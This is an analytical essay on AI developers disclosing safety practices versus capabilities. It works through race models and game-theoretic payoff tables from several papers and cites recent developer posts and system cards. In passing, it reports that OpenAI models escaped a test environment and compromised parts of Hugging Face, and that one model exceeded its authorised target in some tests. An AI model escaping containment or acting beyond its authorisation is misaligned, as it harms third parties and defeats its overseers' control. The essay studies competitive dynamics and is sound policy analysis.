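# Disclosing safety practices versus disclosing capabilities among competing AI developers

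## The two kinds of disclosure and the argument for treating them differently

AI developers, the companies and other organisations that build advanced AI systems, compete for customers, staff and investment. They also publish a good deal about themselves, much of it about how capable their systems are or how carefully they build them. For about ten years, some writers on AI policy have argued that these two kinds of disclosure should be treated differently. They argue that disclosing safety practices builds trust and encourages rivals to be careful in return, while disclosing capabilities can push rivals to hurry and test less.

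One developer might announce that it delayed a release for three weeks of testing. Another might announce that its model completes day-long software tasks.

A rival learns from the delay roughly how much time a competitor was willing to give up. If the rival had planned to cut its own tests short for fear of falling behind, it now has some reason to keep them. It could instead release its own model during the three weeks, if it hears of the delay in time. The statement does not help the rival build a better model, and the rival cannot easily check that the testing happened.

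The software claim is easier to check, at least once the model is public. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives one common way to make it precise. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, times human experts on software tasks and then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. "Day-long" in this sense means that the model has even odds of completing work that would take a skilled newcomer to the project a working day, not that it runs for a day. In May 2026 METR added a warning that its current tasks give unreliable figures above 16 hours. A rival can compare such a figure with those for its own unreleased models. Even in this simple case, the effect depends on the rival's position. It may shorten its testing to catch up if it is a month behind, or decide that it can slow down if it is ahead.

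### What developers disclose

Capability information is anything that lets a rival learn what a developer's systems can do or how fast they are improving. It includes benchmark scores and passing remarks that internal research is going well. Safety-practice information covers what a developer spends, tests, delays or restricts for safety. A safety result is what a test or an accident revealed about how safely a system behaves. A safety technique is know-how for making a system safer, which a rival can copy; the fact that a developer uses the technique is safety-practice information. For example, "we monitor our training runs" describes a practice, the design of the monitor is a technique, and the number of violations it caught is a result.

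Real documents mix these freely. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a post of 18 August, contains all four within a few pages:

- **Capability information:** OpenAI had preliminary evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its frontier safety framework, the published policy that links capabilities to the safeguards they require.
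- **Safety-practice information:** it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and its largest planned run was still on hold. It put the overhead of its new monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing power being monitored.
- **A safety result:** the post refers to an incident in July in which, as Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI models escaped their test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.
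- **A safety technique:** detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every step of its output and pass anything suspicious to slower, more expensive automated investigators.

A developer that wanted to disclose its caution but not its capability would have had trouble writing this post, because the capability was a large part of the reason for the pause. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, saw the pause as a positive sign and a possible guide for others. Axios instead set it beside a statement Anthropic had made a few days earlier, that the safeguards in its own 186-page report made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. That comparison could make the developer that paused first look as if it had lost to a competitor.

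Launch material mixes the two kinds of disclosure just as much. On its page for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and that Astra did so 0% of the time. Directly below that result, OpenAI claims that Astra is the world's best model at using a computer. A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model, covering its tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 begins with advances in coding and mathematical reasoning and moves straight on to the safeguards that stop Fable from performing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Two months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) put a formalised proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, finished in 30 hours, on the same page as the conditions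 for access to the less restricted model.

OpenAI's published frontier governance framework is a purer disclosure of safety practices. It is mostly procedure: which models it covers, how the company assesses and reduces severe risks, and which laws and standards it follows. A rival would learn little from it about how strong any particular model is. The rival would also learn less about what OpenAI gave up in any particular case than it could from the August post.

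### Bostrom on openness

The case for treating kinds of openness differently goes back to *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016), a technical report by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who then directed Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Bostrom judges openness about safety measures and about goals plausibly good in both the short and the long run. He worries that openness about source code, science "and possibly capability" could tighten competition around the time advanced AI arrives.

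Bostrom's 2017 journal article of the same title explains the mechanism in full. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them end up close to the front. A leader with rivals close behind cannot pause for long without losing its lead. Suppose a control method takes six months to design, build and test, and this work can only start once the rest of the system works. A developer with a two-year lead can take the six months and stay ahead, but one with a two-month lead would lose first place, possibly to someone less careful. The same holds for any safety measure that reduces performance, such as one that makes the system run a hundred times slower. A larger group near the front also makes it more likely that at least one member will go ahead without adequate safeguards, and harder for all of them to agree not to.

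Almost all of this concerns code and scientific ideas, which help a rival build better AI. A statement that a model can do day-long tasks may not help with that, but it changes what the rival believes, and any harm has to come through the rival's reaction. Bostrom says much less about this kind of disclosure. He addresses it mainly in a footnote to a simple race model in which transparency about capability worsens the race even when it reveals nothing useful for design. Readers who cite him against disclosing capability often seem to be relying on his argument about code.

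He also sees benefits in openness about capability. It lets governments see when and where they would need to intervene, perhaps by nationalising a leading project, and gives everyone else a clearer view of what is coming. It could also make forecasts of the risks more accurate, so that more money goes into safety in the cases where safety work turns out to matter most. He calls the overall effect mixed, but leans towards thinking that wider foresight helps with the political problem of who controls advanced AI and to what end. None of these benefits requires publishing technical details.

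By contrast, Bostrom calls openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", provided that it does not spill over too much into other kinds of openness. He thinks that people fool themselves more easily about a system's safety than about its abilities, because they get less objective feedback about safety, and that outsiders can correct for this. This is a reason to share methods and risk analyses with external researchers, but it has little to do with trust between rivals. He does not directly discuss what happens when one developer tells another that it has been careful. He comes closest when he suggests that openness about values, goals and governance might foster trust and ease the pressure to trade safety for competitive advantage, especially if each competitor expects to gain something from a rival's success.

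### The trust argument

Three researchers then at OpenAI made the argument about trust explicit in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019). They argue that a developer may want to be careful and still cut corners because it expects others to do so. Careful development takes time and money, and if being first is worth a lot, a careful developer also risks losing that advantage. When every developer reasons this way, they finish in about the same order as they would have otherwise, but with riskier systems. The argument holds only if being first brings at least a moderate advantage, and the researchers grant that it may not.

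"Cooperating", in their usage, means keeping up an acceptable level of investment in safety, security and social impact. The developers can go on competing over everything else. Let *p* be the probability that one developer assigns to its rival being careful. Its payoff is *a* if both are careful, *b* if it alone is careful, *c* if it alone cuts corners and *d* if both do. Being careful is then the better choice when

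*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*.

Askell and colleagues derive five conditions that favor care from this inequality: high trust (*p*), a large shared gain from mutual care (*a*), low exposure if the other side does not reciprocate (*b*), little advantage from exploiting a careful rival (*c*), and a bad outcome when nobody is careful (*d*). Information about safety practices affects trust. A developer that shows it is careful raises its rival's *p*, which may lead the rival to be careful too. The rival's care then raises the first developer's trust. The reverse can also happen, when evidence of corner-cutting lowers trust on both sides.

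Whether a higher *p* helps depends on the other four numbers, however. Some illustrative payoffs:

| Situation | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* | Being careful pays when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each prefers to match a careful rival | 10 | 0 | 7 | 4 | *p* is above 4/7, about 57% |
| Exploiting a careful rival pays best | 10 | 0 | 12 | 4 | never |
| One careful developer is nearly enough | 10 | 5 | 12 | 0 | *p* is below 5/7, about 71% |

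With the top row's payoffs, a believable report of three weeks' testing could change a rival's mind. With the middle row's, even certainty that the other side is careful changes nothing, because 12 is more than 10. With the bottom row's, a developer most wants to avoid an outcome where nobody is careful, so it takes care if it thinks the rival will not, and relaxes once it learns that the rival will. Askell and colleagues acknowledge in their notes that more trust lowers the incentive to cooperate in such games.

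Developers release model after model, so the prospect of retaliation next time makes exploiting a careful rival less attractive now. This can turn the middle row into something like the top one. A developer then has to expect its rival to be careful if the developer is careful, and to stop being careful if the developer does. Each side must therefore be able to see what the other did. The paper acknowledges this as a weakness, because it may be unclear whether a company is living up to an agreement, and a company can fall short without meaning to.

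They recommend that developers explain release decisions, admit outside visitors and open individual systems to scrutiny, preferably in steps, so that neither side ever has much to gain by backing out. They do not conclude that developers should publish everything, because some information would help people misuse a system, and some is private or tied to proprietary code.

The problem they described in 2019 was major news by the summer of 2026. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking Washington to back an international framework for slowing AI development, while no company felt able to slow down alone.

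### The two claims

The case for treating the two kinds of disclosure differently rests on the claims that developers will take more care when they see a rival taking care, and will hurry at the expense of safety when they see a rival's capabilities.

Both kinds of disclosure affect the inequality. Evidence of care raises *p*. Evidence that a rival is close behind raises *c*, the gain from cutting corners while the other side does not, and Askell and colleagues expect close front-runners to find cooperation harder. But capability information can also show that the gap is wide, which may lower *c*. It also matters for trust, because developers who have agreed to slow down, or who are each slowing down in the hope that the others will, need to observe one another's capabilities. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that mutual restraint is harder to sustain when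 two firms can hide their internal progress until deployment, because a firm that abandons restraint can build a larger lead before its rival responds. If they are right, secrecy about capability could itself lead developers to rush.

The claim about caution holds only if the rival believes the report, does not treat the delay as a chance to get ahead, and has payoffs closer to the top row of the table than to the other two. Nobody can infer those payoffs from a developer's public statements.

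Different kinds of evidence bear on different parts of the argument. Mathematical models show what follows from assumptions about what developers know and want, but not whether those assumptions are true. Experiments show how people behave under rules the experimenter sets. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players responded both to their opponent's last choice and to their own position in the race, but players in a game differ greatly from a company with investors. The published record shows what real developers disclosed and what their rivals did afterwards, but seldom why. Aviation and pharmaceuticals can show whether competing firms manage to share safety data for years, but those markets may differ from AI in the ways that matter here.

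## Race models in which developers learn how capable their rivals are

Bostrom's footnote on transparency rests on a race model, a mathematical game in which developers trade safety against the chance of being first. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built the model in *Racing to the Precipice* to find out what makes such a race more dangerous. Stronger rivalry raised the risk of disaster, and in most cases so did having more competitors. More surprisingly, the risk also rose as developers learned about one another's capabilities and about their own.

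### The game

Each developer has a capability *x*, which is equally likely to be any value between 0 and a maximum *μ*. It chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow it down, so its score in the race is *x* − *s*. Only the developer with the highest score builds advanced AI. The winner's system works safely with probability equal to the winner's *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster.

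A developer's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a developer values a rival's safe win as much as its own, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe win no better than a disaster.

The maximum capability, *μ*, determines how much capability matters relative to cutting corners on safety. At *μ* = 1, a developer that drops every precaution gains as much as the full capability gap between the weakest possible competitor and the strongest. At *μ* = 5, dropping every precaution makes up only a fifth of that gap, so developers have less reason to do it.

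Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer could do better by changing only its own choice. They do this under three conditions. With no information, no developer knows anyone's capability, including its own. With private information, each developer knows only its own capability, and with public information, each knows everyone's.

### Two developers, with and without information

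Suppose there are two developers and neither knows any capability. They are in the same position, so they choose the same *s*, and each wins half the time. If one of them lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, it turns a narrow loss into a win with probability *ε*/*μ*. Winning pays *s* and losing pays (1 − *e*) × *s*, so the switch is worth *e* × *s*. The cost is that, in the half of cases where the developer would have won anyway, its system is now less safe by *ε*. In equilibrium the gain and the cost balance:

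*e* × *s* / *μ* = 1/2, which gives *s* = *μ*/(2*e*), or 1 if that is larger than 1.

With *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, both developers choose a safety of 1/2, and the risk of disaster is 50%.

Now suppose that both capabilities are public, and call the difference between them the gap. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the laggard can overtake it by going just below *s* − gap. That would give the laggard a payoff of about *s* − gap, compared with (1 − *e*) × *s* for letting the leader win. Overtaking pays only if

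*s* − gap > (1 − *e*) × *s*, that is, if *s* > gap/*e*.

The leader can therefore take precautions only up to gap/*e*, so its safety is the smaller of 1 and gap/*e*. The laggard loses but still puts pressure on the leader. At *e* = 1, the laggard abandons all precautions, and the leader would lose first place if it took any more than it already does.

With *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1 again, safety equals the revealed gap in capability, so a gap of 0.8 leads to a safety of 0.8. The average gap between two randomly chosen capabilities is 1/3, so the average risk is 2/3, compared with 1/2 when nobody knows any capabilities. But in one race out of four the gap is wider than 0.5, and revealing it makes the developers safer.

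### What a developer can actually choose

A developer deciding whether to publish its test results already has them and cannot choose not to know its own capability, so the 50% figure is the wrong comparison. Armstrong and colleagues defended the no-information case in 2013 by arguing that researchers knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Some of that uncertainty remains, but a developer that has tested a finished model is much closer to the private-information case, and publishing the results moves it towards the public-information case.

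With two developers and private information, a developer with capability *x* chooses a safety of *x*/(1 + *e*), again with a maximum of 1. Strong developers take more precautions because they expect to win anyway, while weak ones take more risk to improve their chances. In the example with *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, the winner's capability averages 2/3, its safety averages 1/3, and the risk is 2/3. The risk is the same with public information, so all the extra danger in the example comes from developers learning their own capability rather than their rivals'.

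The formulas in the paper give these risks of disaster for other values:

| Enmity *e* | Maximum capability *μ* | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 5 | 0% | 5% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 3% | 10% |

Armstrong and colleagues describe private information as safer than public information at maximum enmity, but under their formulas this is true only when *μ* is above 1. When *μ* is 1 or lower, the two are equally safe. They also note, though not in their abstract, that public information can be safer when both *e* and *μ* are low, as in the fourth row.

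When capabilities are private, only weak developers take big risks, so a reckless developer can win only if both are weak. When they are public, a reckless developer can win whenever the two are close in capability. As *μ* grows, the probability that both are weak falls as 1/*μ*², while the probability that they are close falls only as 1/*μ*. Publishing capabilities therefore multiplies the risk most in races that are already fairly safe. The absolute increase can still be large, as in the third row, where the risk rises from about one in twenty to almost one in five.

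The risk is higher with more competitors in most of these cases. With five developers at *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, it is 80% with no information and 83% with either private or public information.

Enmity is the easiest part of the game to change by agreement. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge by every developer to give away a share of any enormous profits from advanced AI. The winner then has less to gain at the loser's expense, which affects developers' choices in the same way as lower enmity. If *e* is 1, the developers pledge 90% of the prize, and they consider the donation half as bad as a disaster, effective enmity falls to about 0.18. A leader whose rivals know it is only 0.1 ahead then chooses a safety of 0.55 instead of 0.1. This result depends on every competitor signing and on the winner honouring the pledge.

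### When the better developer can lose

In *Racing to the Precipice* the highest score always wins, however small the lead. Real research involves more luck than that. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep the rest of the game and make the contest noisy. They write about states racing for a military technology, but the mathematics would be the same for companies. The chance of winning becomes

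1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × lead)),

where the lead is a developer's score minus its rival's. The number *m* is decisiveness, how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. At *m* = 0 the race is a coin toss. A lead of 0.1 wins 52% of the time at *m* = 1, 65% at *m* = 6 and 88% at *m* = 20. As *m* grows without limit, the game turns back into the one that Armstrong and colleagues studied.

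Noise matters most when two developers know that they are equally capable. Trimming safety by *ε* now raises the chance of winning by only *m* × *ε*/4. Balancing gain against loss as before gives a safety of 2/(*m* × *e*), capped at 1. At *e* = 1, equal rivals take full precautions for any *m* up to 2. Their safety falls to a third at *m* = 6 and a tenth at *m* = 20, and reaches zero only when the better score is certain to win.

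Solving the equations of the noisy game for the two gaps used earlier, with *e* = 1 and public information, gives these results:

| Gap | Disaster risk if the higher score always wins | Leader's safety at *m* = 6 | Laggard's safety at *m* = 6 | Disaster risk at *m* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 0.37 | 0.30 | 66% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 0.79 | 0.21 | 33% |

Noise makes the close race much less dangerous, because neither developer gains enough from skimping on safety to do it. But the lopsided race becomes somewhat more dangerous, because the developer that is behind now wins about a fifth of the time if it skimps on safety.

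Emery-Xu and colleagues find that revealing capabilities has two opposing effects. Developers may learn that they are far apart and compete less, or learn that they are close and cut safety sharply. Both effects appear in the example with *μ* = 1, *e* = 1 and no noise, where a developer with private information chooses a safety of *x*/2. Publishing both capabilities raises the winner's safety if the laggard has less than half the leader's capability, and lowers it otherwise. Each case occurs half the time, and the two effects cancel out on average.

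Which effect is stronger depends on decisiveness. In the paper's main computed example, with *μ* = 1.44 and *e* = 0.9, public information is safer than private information when *m* is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. As luck comes to matter more, close rivals who know they are close raise their safety quickly, because each can see that a small cut in safety no longer improves its chances much. Developers with private information adjust more slowly because they expect the winner and the loser to be some distance apart, so a slightly larger role for luck hardly changes their chances.

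The danger above *m* = 6 may not be very large at these values. With *μ* = 1.44 and *e* = 0.9, the formulas for a race without luck give a risk of 49.5% under both conditions, so the disadvantage of public information must shrink again as the outcome becomes certain. With a higher *μ*, the disadvantage would persist, as the third row of the earlier table shows.

A race in which developers know no one's capabilities, including their own, is always at least as safe as one in which each knows only its own. Higher decisiveness raises the risk under nearly all the values that Emery-Xu and colleagues tried, whatever the developers know. Neither result favours secrecy or openness as such.

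### When losers can cause disasters too

Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can do damage. A developer that loses the race may still run dangerous tests along the way. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment, which shows that an AI system can do harm before its developer releases it.

In the extended game, overall safety is a weighted average of the two developers' choices. The winner's weight, *γ*, runs from 1, as in the original game, down to 1/2, where both count equally. Lower values of *γ* make the race more dangerous. With no information, no luck, *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, safety is *γ*/2, so the risk rises from 50% at *γ* = 1 to 75% at *γ* = 1/2. Each developer gets less of the benefit of its own precautions and so takes fewer, much as countries underinvest in cutting emissions. When *e* is below 1, lower values of *γ* also make weak developers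 more careful, because their choices matter even if they lose. But the reduction in precautions outweighs this added care in the computed examples, including those with public information at *m* = 5 and *m* = 10.

Knowing that a rival is far behind is less reassuring in this version, because a rival with no real chance of winning may still be able to cause an accident.

### Do wide gaps calm a race?

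Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with historical cases. The launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed the United States that the Soviet Union was closer than it had thought, and a space race followed. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret and did not set off a race with its rivals. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, most states can see that they are far behind the nuclear powers and do not try to catch up.

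The fourth case, the missile race, fits less well. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping that the Americans would give up, but they built faster. By 1961, when the United States learned that its estimates were wrong, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues classify this as private information, because the Soviet leadership never backed up its claims, and they suggest that credible disclosure might have prevented the race. Disclosing the true numbers may have done so, because they would have shown the United States that it was ahead. But the US Air Force did believe that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and this belief did not make the United States slow down. The four cases were also chosen to illustrate the theory, so they cannot test it, and the stakes in most of them were war or national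 prestige more than accidents.

The calming effect also has limits in other models. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a laggard holds back from using a risky technology until it catches up if the rivalry is moderate or the laggard is not very capable. This result does not cover a capable laggard in a bitter rivalry. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an earlier model by Stafford and co-authors in which a wider gap raises the risk when enmity is high.

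*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can each either pause or race at a 15% risk of catastrophe, which can be worse than losing to the other state. For some parameter values, the leader pauses because it is likely to win anyway, and the laggard races because the leader's pause gives it a chance. When the two are nearly even, both tend to race unless they think a catastrophe would be bad enough. More uncertainty about the technology widens the range in which pausing is rational. This agrees with the finding on decisiveness, but the two models are too similar in design to count as independent evidence. Human players may be even harder to dissuade from racing, since those in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* made more unsafe choices when they fell behind.

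### How decisive is the race to build advanced AI?

Nobody has measured *m* for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be low when a field is new and its path unclear, and high when a technology builds on an existing one. Their example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from 44 tons to one pound, and scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the United States could forecast fairly accurately how long the remaining work would take. Development spending then rose sharply, and safety spending fell relative to it.

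In a plain-language summary of their work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager cite the AI industry as evidence against the older model, which leaves out luck. They observe that leading developers regularly publish capability results and still invest significantly in safety research, which that model would not predict. This is weak evidence, because a developer can spend a great deal on safety and still test less than it would without rivals, and the models are about that difference.

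Their journal article also relied on a survey in which experts gave even odds of AI outperforming people at all job tasks by 2060. The article placed AI closer to the early, uncertain stage, where openness about capability helps. Progress since then has been much faster. By their account, if competitors believe progress is rapid and predictable, that suggests they think *m* is high, which is when publishing capabilities can do harm. But a lead on this year's models may not decide who eventually wins, or there may be no single winner. The summary warns readers against relying too much on any one model, including this one.

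### What the models leave out

In the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Emery-Xu and colleagues, developers choose their safety once, so nobody can slow down, see whether the other side does the same, and speed up again if it does not. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, point out that questions about observing a rival's behaviour do not arise in the one-shot game. In their model, two firms keep advancing until they decide to stop. If news of a stop travels too slowly, both firms may keep advancing forever, which makes disaster certain. But when the firms trust each other only moderately, faster news can tempt each to wait until the other has stopped. Early stopping can then break down before still faster news restores it.

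Capability information can also support restraint when firms interact repeatedly. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that see each other's progress only when they deploy models. If the danger is too low, joint restraint cannot last, however short the delay between building a model and deploying it. At intermediate levels of danger, it can last only if that delay is below a certain limit, and at high levels it can last whatever the delay. Racing remains a possible equilibrium in every case, so seeing a rival's capability can make restraint possible but does not guarantee it.

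The one-shot models also assume that the information revealed about capabilities is accurate. But a leader has a reason to exaggerate its lead, because if its rival thinks the gap is wide, the leader can take more precautions without losing first place. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they take what developers know about their rivals as given, whereas real competitors decide what to reveal and may spy on one another.

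Finally, no developer in these games sees how careful its rival is before choosing its own safety. Even "public information" covers only capability. This can make a large difference to the risk. In the game without luck, with *e* = 0.5 and a gap of 0.1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the risk is 80%. If the leader could visibly commit to complete safety before the laggard chose, the laggard would overtake it with a safety of just under 0.9, and the risk would fall to about 10%. The leader would lose the race but still be better off, with a payoff of about 0.45 instead of 0.2. At *e* = 1, the leader would get nothing from its rival's success, so it would have no reason to commit.

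## Race models in which developers see how careful their rivals are

In other models, developers see each other's precautions and react. Whether this makes anyone more careful depends on the payoffs, how soon developers learn what precautions a rival is taking, and how much the rival can gain in the meantime.

### When knowing about a rival's caution matters

Two textbook games show why the payoffs should be considered first. In both, two developers each choose to be safe or fast. The numbers are illustrative.

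In the prisoner's dilemma, each developer gets 3 if both are safe and 1 if both are fast. If only one is fast, it gets 5 and the safe one gets 0. If they play only once, each does better by going fast whatever its rival does, so a report about the rival's precautions would not change its choice.

In an assurance game, each gets 4 if both are safe and 2 if both are fast. If only one is fast, it gets 3 and the safe one gets 0. Caution is now the best reply to caution. If *p* is again the probability that the rival is safe, being safe gives 4*p* on average, and being fast gives 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which is *p* + 2. Caution pays when

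4*p* > *p* + 2, that is, when *p* > 2/3.

A believable report that raises a developer's estimate of the probability from 60% to 70% makes it switch from going fast to acting safely, but one that raises the estimate from 30% to 60% doesn't change what it does.

The games differ in whether a developer gains more by racing against a safe rival than by being safe alongside it. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, this depends on the level of danger. When the risk of disaster is low compared with the profits from better technology, a developer keeps advancing whatever its rival does. When the risk is high, it wants to stop if and only if its rival stops. The same two developers could therefore move from the first game to the second as their systems become more dangerous, and reports of caution could start to affect what they do.

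People disagree about which game describes the competition among AI developers. Abraham, Kavner and Moon call it a prisoner's dilemma in their RAND report, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay that lets readers enter their own estimates of the probability of doom, takes the opposite view. Fudenberg and Koh begin with an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. An interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered "I think so", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed.

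A preference for a joint pause over a joint race doesn't show which game the companies are playing, because players in a prisoner's dilemma also prefer the joint pause, which has a payoff of 3 instead of 1. To tell the games apart, we would have to know whether either company would keep going if it were sure that the other had stopped.

### How soon a breach has to come to light

Askell and colleagues point out that repeated rounds can make caution worthwhile, even when exploiting a careful rival is the best choice in a single round, as long as each developer can see what the other did.

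Another textbook calculation shows how quickly the news of a breach has to arrive. Call the payoffs *T* for being fast alone, *R* for being safe together and *P* for being fast together. Let *δ* be the weight a developer gives to the next period compared with the current one. Suppose that the rival notices a breach after *L* periods and then goes fast for good. A developer that cuts corners gets *T* for *L* periods and *P* afterwards, which averages out, with later periods weighted less, to (1 − *δ*^*L*) × *T* + *δ*^*L* × *P*. Staying safe gives *R*. Caution therefore holds if

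*δ*^*L* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

With the payoffs above, *T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1, so the right-hand side is 1/2. At *δ* = 0.9, the left-hand side is 0.53 after six periods and 0.48 after seven, so the rival must see the breach within six periods. The limit is 68 periods at *δ* = 0.99 and one period at *δ* = 0.5.

The weight *δ* reflects both a developer's impatience and the chance that the race ends. If there is a 10% chance in each period that somebody wins the race, *δ* is at most 0.9 even for a developer that cares about the future as much as the present. Developers that think the race will end soon have less reason to fear retaliation, so they will stay careful only if they learn of each other's conduct faster.

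Faster news does not always help, since it can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first. In a worked example from Fudenberg and Koh, each firm would stop if the other did, but sees only about an 8% chance that its rival is the kind of firm that ever stops. If news of a stop takes, on average, more than about 2.3 times as long to arrive as racing takes to end in disaster, both firms stopping at once can be an equilibrium, because waiting for confirmation would be too dangerous. With somewhat faster news, waiting becomes tempting, and both firms race until disaster in every equilibrium. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the average delay falls below about 0.56 times the average time to disaster. These figures come from a very dangerous race in which stopping is permanent, so they are a poor guide to the effects of a three-week delay for testing.

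### Conditional safety in a race with a prize

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) adds a finish line to the repeated dilemma. A safe developer needs *W* rounds to finish. An unsafe one avoids the cost of precautions, *c*, and moves *s* times as fast. In every round the two share a market benefit *b* in proportion to their speed, and whoever finishes first takes a prize *B*. A developer that is unsafe throughout has a probability *p*ᵣ of a disaster that wipes out everything it has gained. Outsiders may also detect unsafe development in any round, and the unsafe developer then earns nothing from that round's market.

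There are three kinds of player. One is always safe, and one is always unsafe. The third, which follows conditional safety, is safe in the first round and then copies its rival's previous move. It sees that move perfectly and without losing any payoff.

Han and colleagues simulate a population of 100 players who tend to copy those doing better, rather than working out what a perfectly rational player would do, and ask which behaviour takes over. Their test for this is risk dominance. When there are two strategies, the risk-dominant one does better on average against a rival equally likely to play either. In the assurance game above, being fast is risk-dominant, because caution is the better choice only if the rival is cautious with a probability above 2/3, and the test sets that probability at 1/2. A population could therefore settle on a fast race that leaves everyone worse off.

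**Short races.** Suppose that the prize is large and close enough to swamp the market benefits. Count the average payoff per round of two safe developers, who share the prize, as 1 each. Two unsafe developers share it sooner but may lose it, so each gets (1 − *p*ᵣ) × *s*. An unsafe developer facing a safe one takes the whole prize and gets twice as much, while the safe one gets nothing. Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones when 1 > (1 − *p*ᵣ) × *s*, or

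*p*ᵣ > 1 − 1/*s*.

Safety passes the test of risk dominance when 1 + 0 > (1 − *p*ᵣ) × 2*s* + (1 − *p*ᵣ) × *s*, or

*p*ᵣ > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

If cutting corners makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, developers end up unsafe when the risk of disaster is below 0.78 and safe when it is above. Being unsafe leaves them better off only when the risk is below 0.33, so between 0.33 and 0.78 they would all gain from safety but still end up unsafe. With five developers in the race, this dilemma extends up to a risk of 0.94, because one unsafe developer is enough to take the prize from all the safe ones.

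The same payoffs also show when a developer would respond to knowing, before the start, that its rival will be safe throughout:

| Disaster risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Being safe pays if the rival is safe with probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 | 1.05 | 2.1 | never |
| 60% | 1 | 0.6 | 1.2 | never |
| 70% | 1 | 0.45 | 0.9 | above 82% |
| 90% | 1 | 0.15 | 0.3 | above 18% |

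When the risk of disaster is 60%, the race between developers is a prisoner's dilemma. Above two thirds, it becomes an assurance game, and a credible promise of caution could change the outcome. When the risk is between two thirds and 78%, such a promise could get two developers out of the dilemma without a regulator.

However, conditional safety does not help in the short race, where its threshold is the same 0.78. By the time a conditionally safe developer sees its rival cut corners, the rival already has a lead from the first round. That lead may be only half a round out of a hundred, but in this model it decides who gets the whole prize.

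The result depends on this strong assumption. If such a small lead left both developers about equally likely to win the prize, the conditionally safe developer would do almost as well as an unsafe rival. With those payoffs, the same test gives a threshold of 1 − 1/*s*, or 0.33, and the dilemma disappears. Results in the race models without observation also depend heavily on how decisive a small lead is.

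**Long races.** When the prize is very distant, only the round-by-round market matters. Han and colleagues use *b* = 4, *c* = 1 and *s* = 1.5 in their main examples. Their formulas then give these thresholds for the disaster risk:

| Chance per round that outsiders detect unsafe development | Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones above | Always being safe wins out above | Conditional safety wins out above |
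|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 64% | 25% |
| 20% | 48% | 46% | 24% |
| 40% | 40% | 18% | 20% |
| 50% | 33% | any risk | 17% |

A developer that is always safe needs no information about its rival, so the difference between the last two columns shows the value of seeing the rival's precautions. That value is highest when there is no outside detection. A safe developer then earns only 0.6 a round against an unsafe one, which earns 2.4. If the safe developer switches to conditional safety, both earn 2. Conditional safety therefore works mainly by protecting the safe developer, which gains 1.4, and less by punishing the unsafe one, which loses 0.4.

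When outsiders are likely to detect unsafe developers, it is a mistake for a developer to respond to a rival's corner-cutting by cutting corners too. If the rival is caught, a developer that has stayed safe gets the whole market for that round, but one that has retaliated may also be caught.

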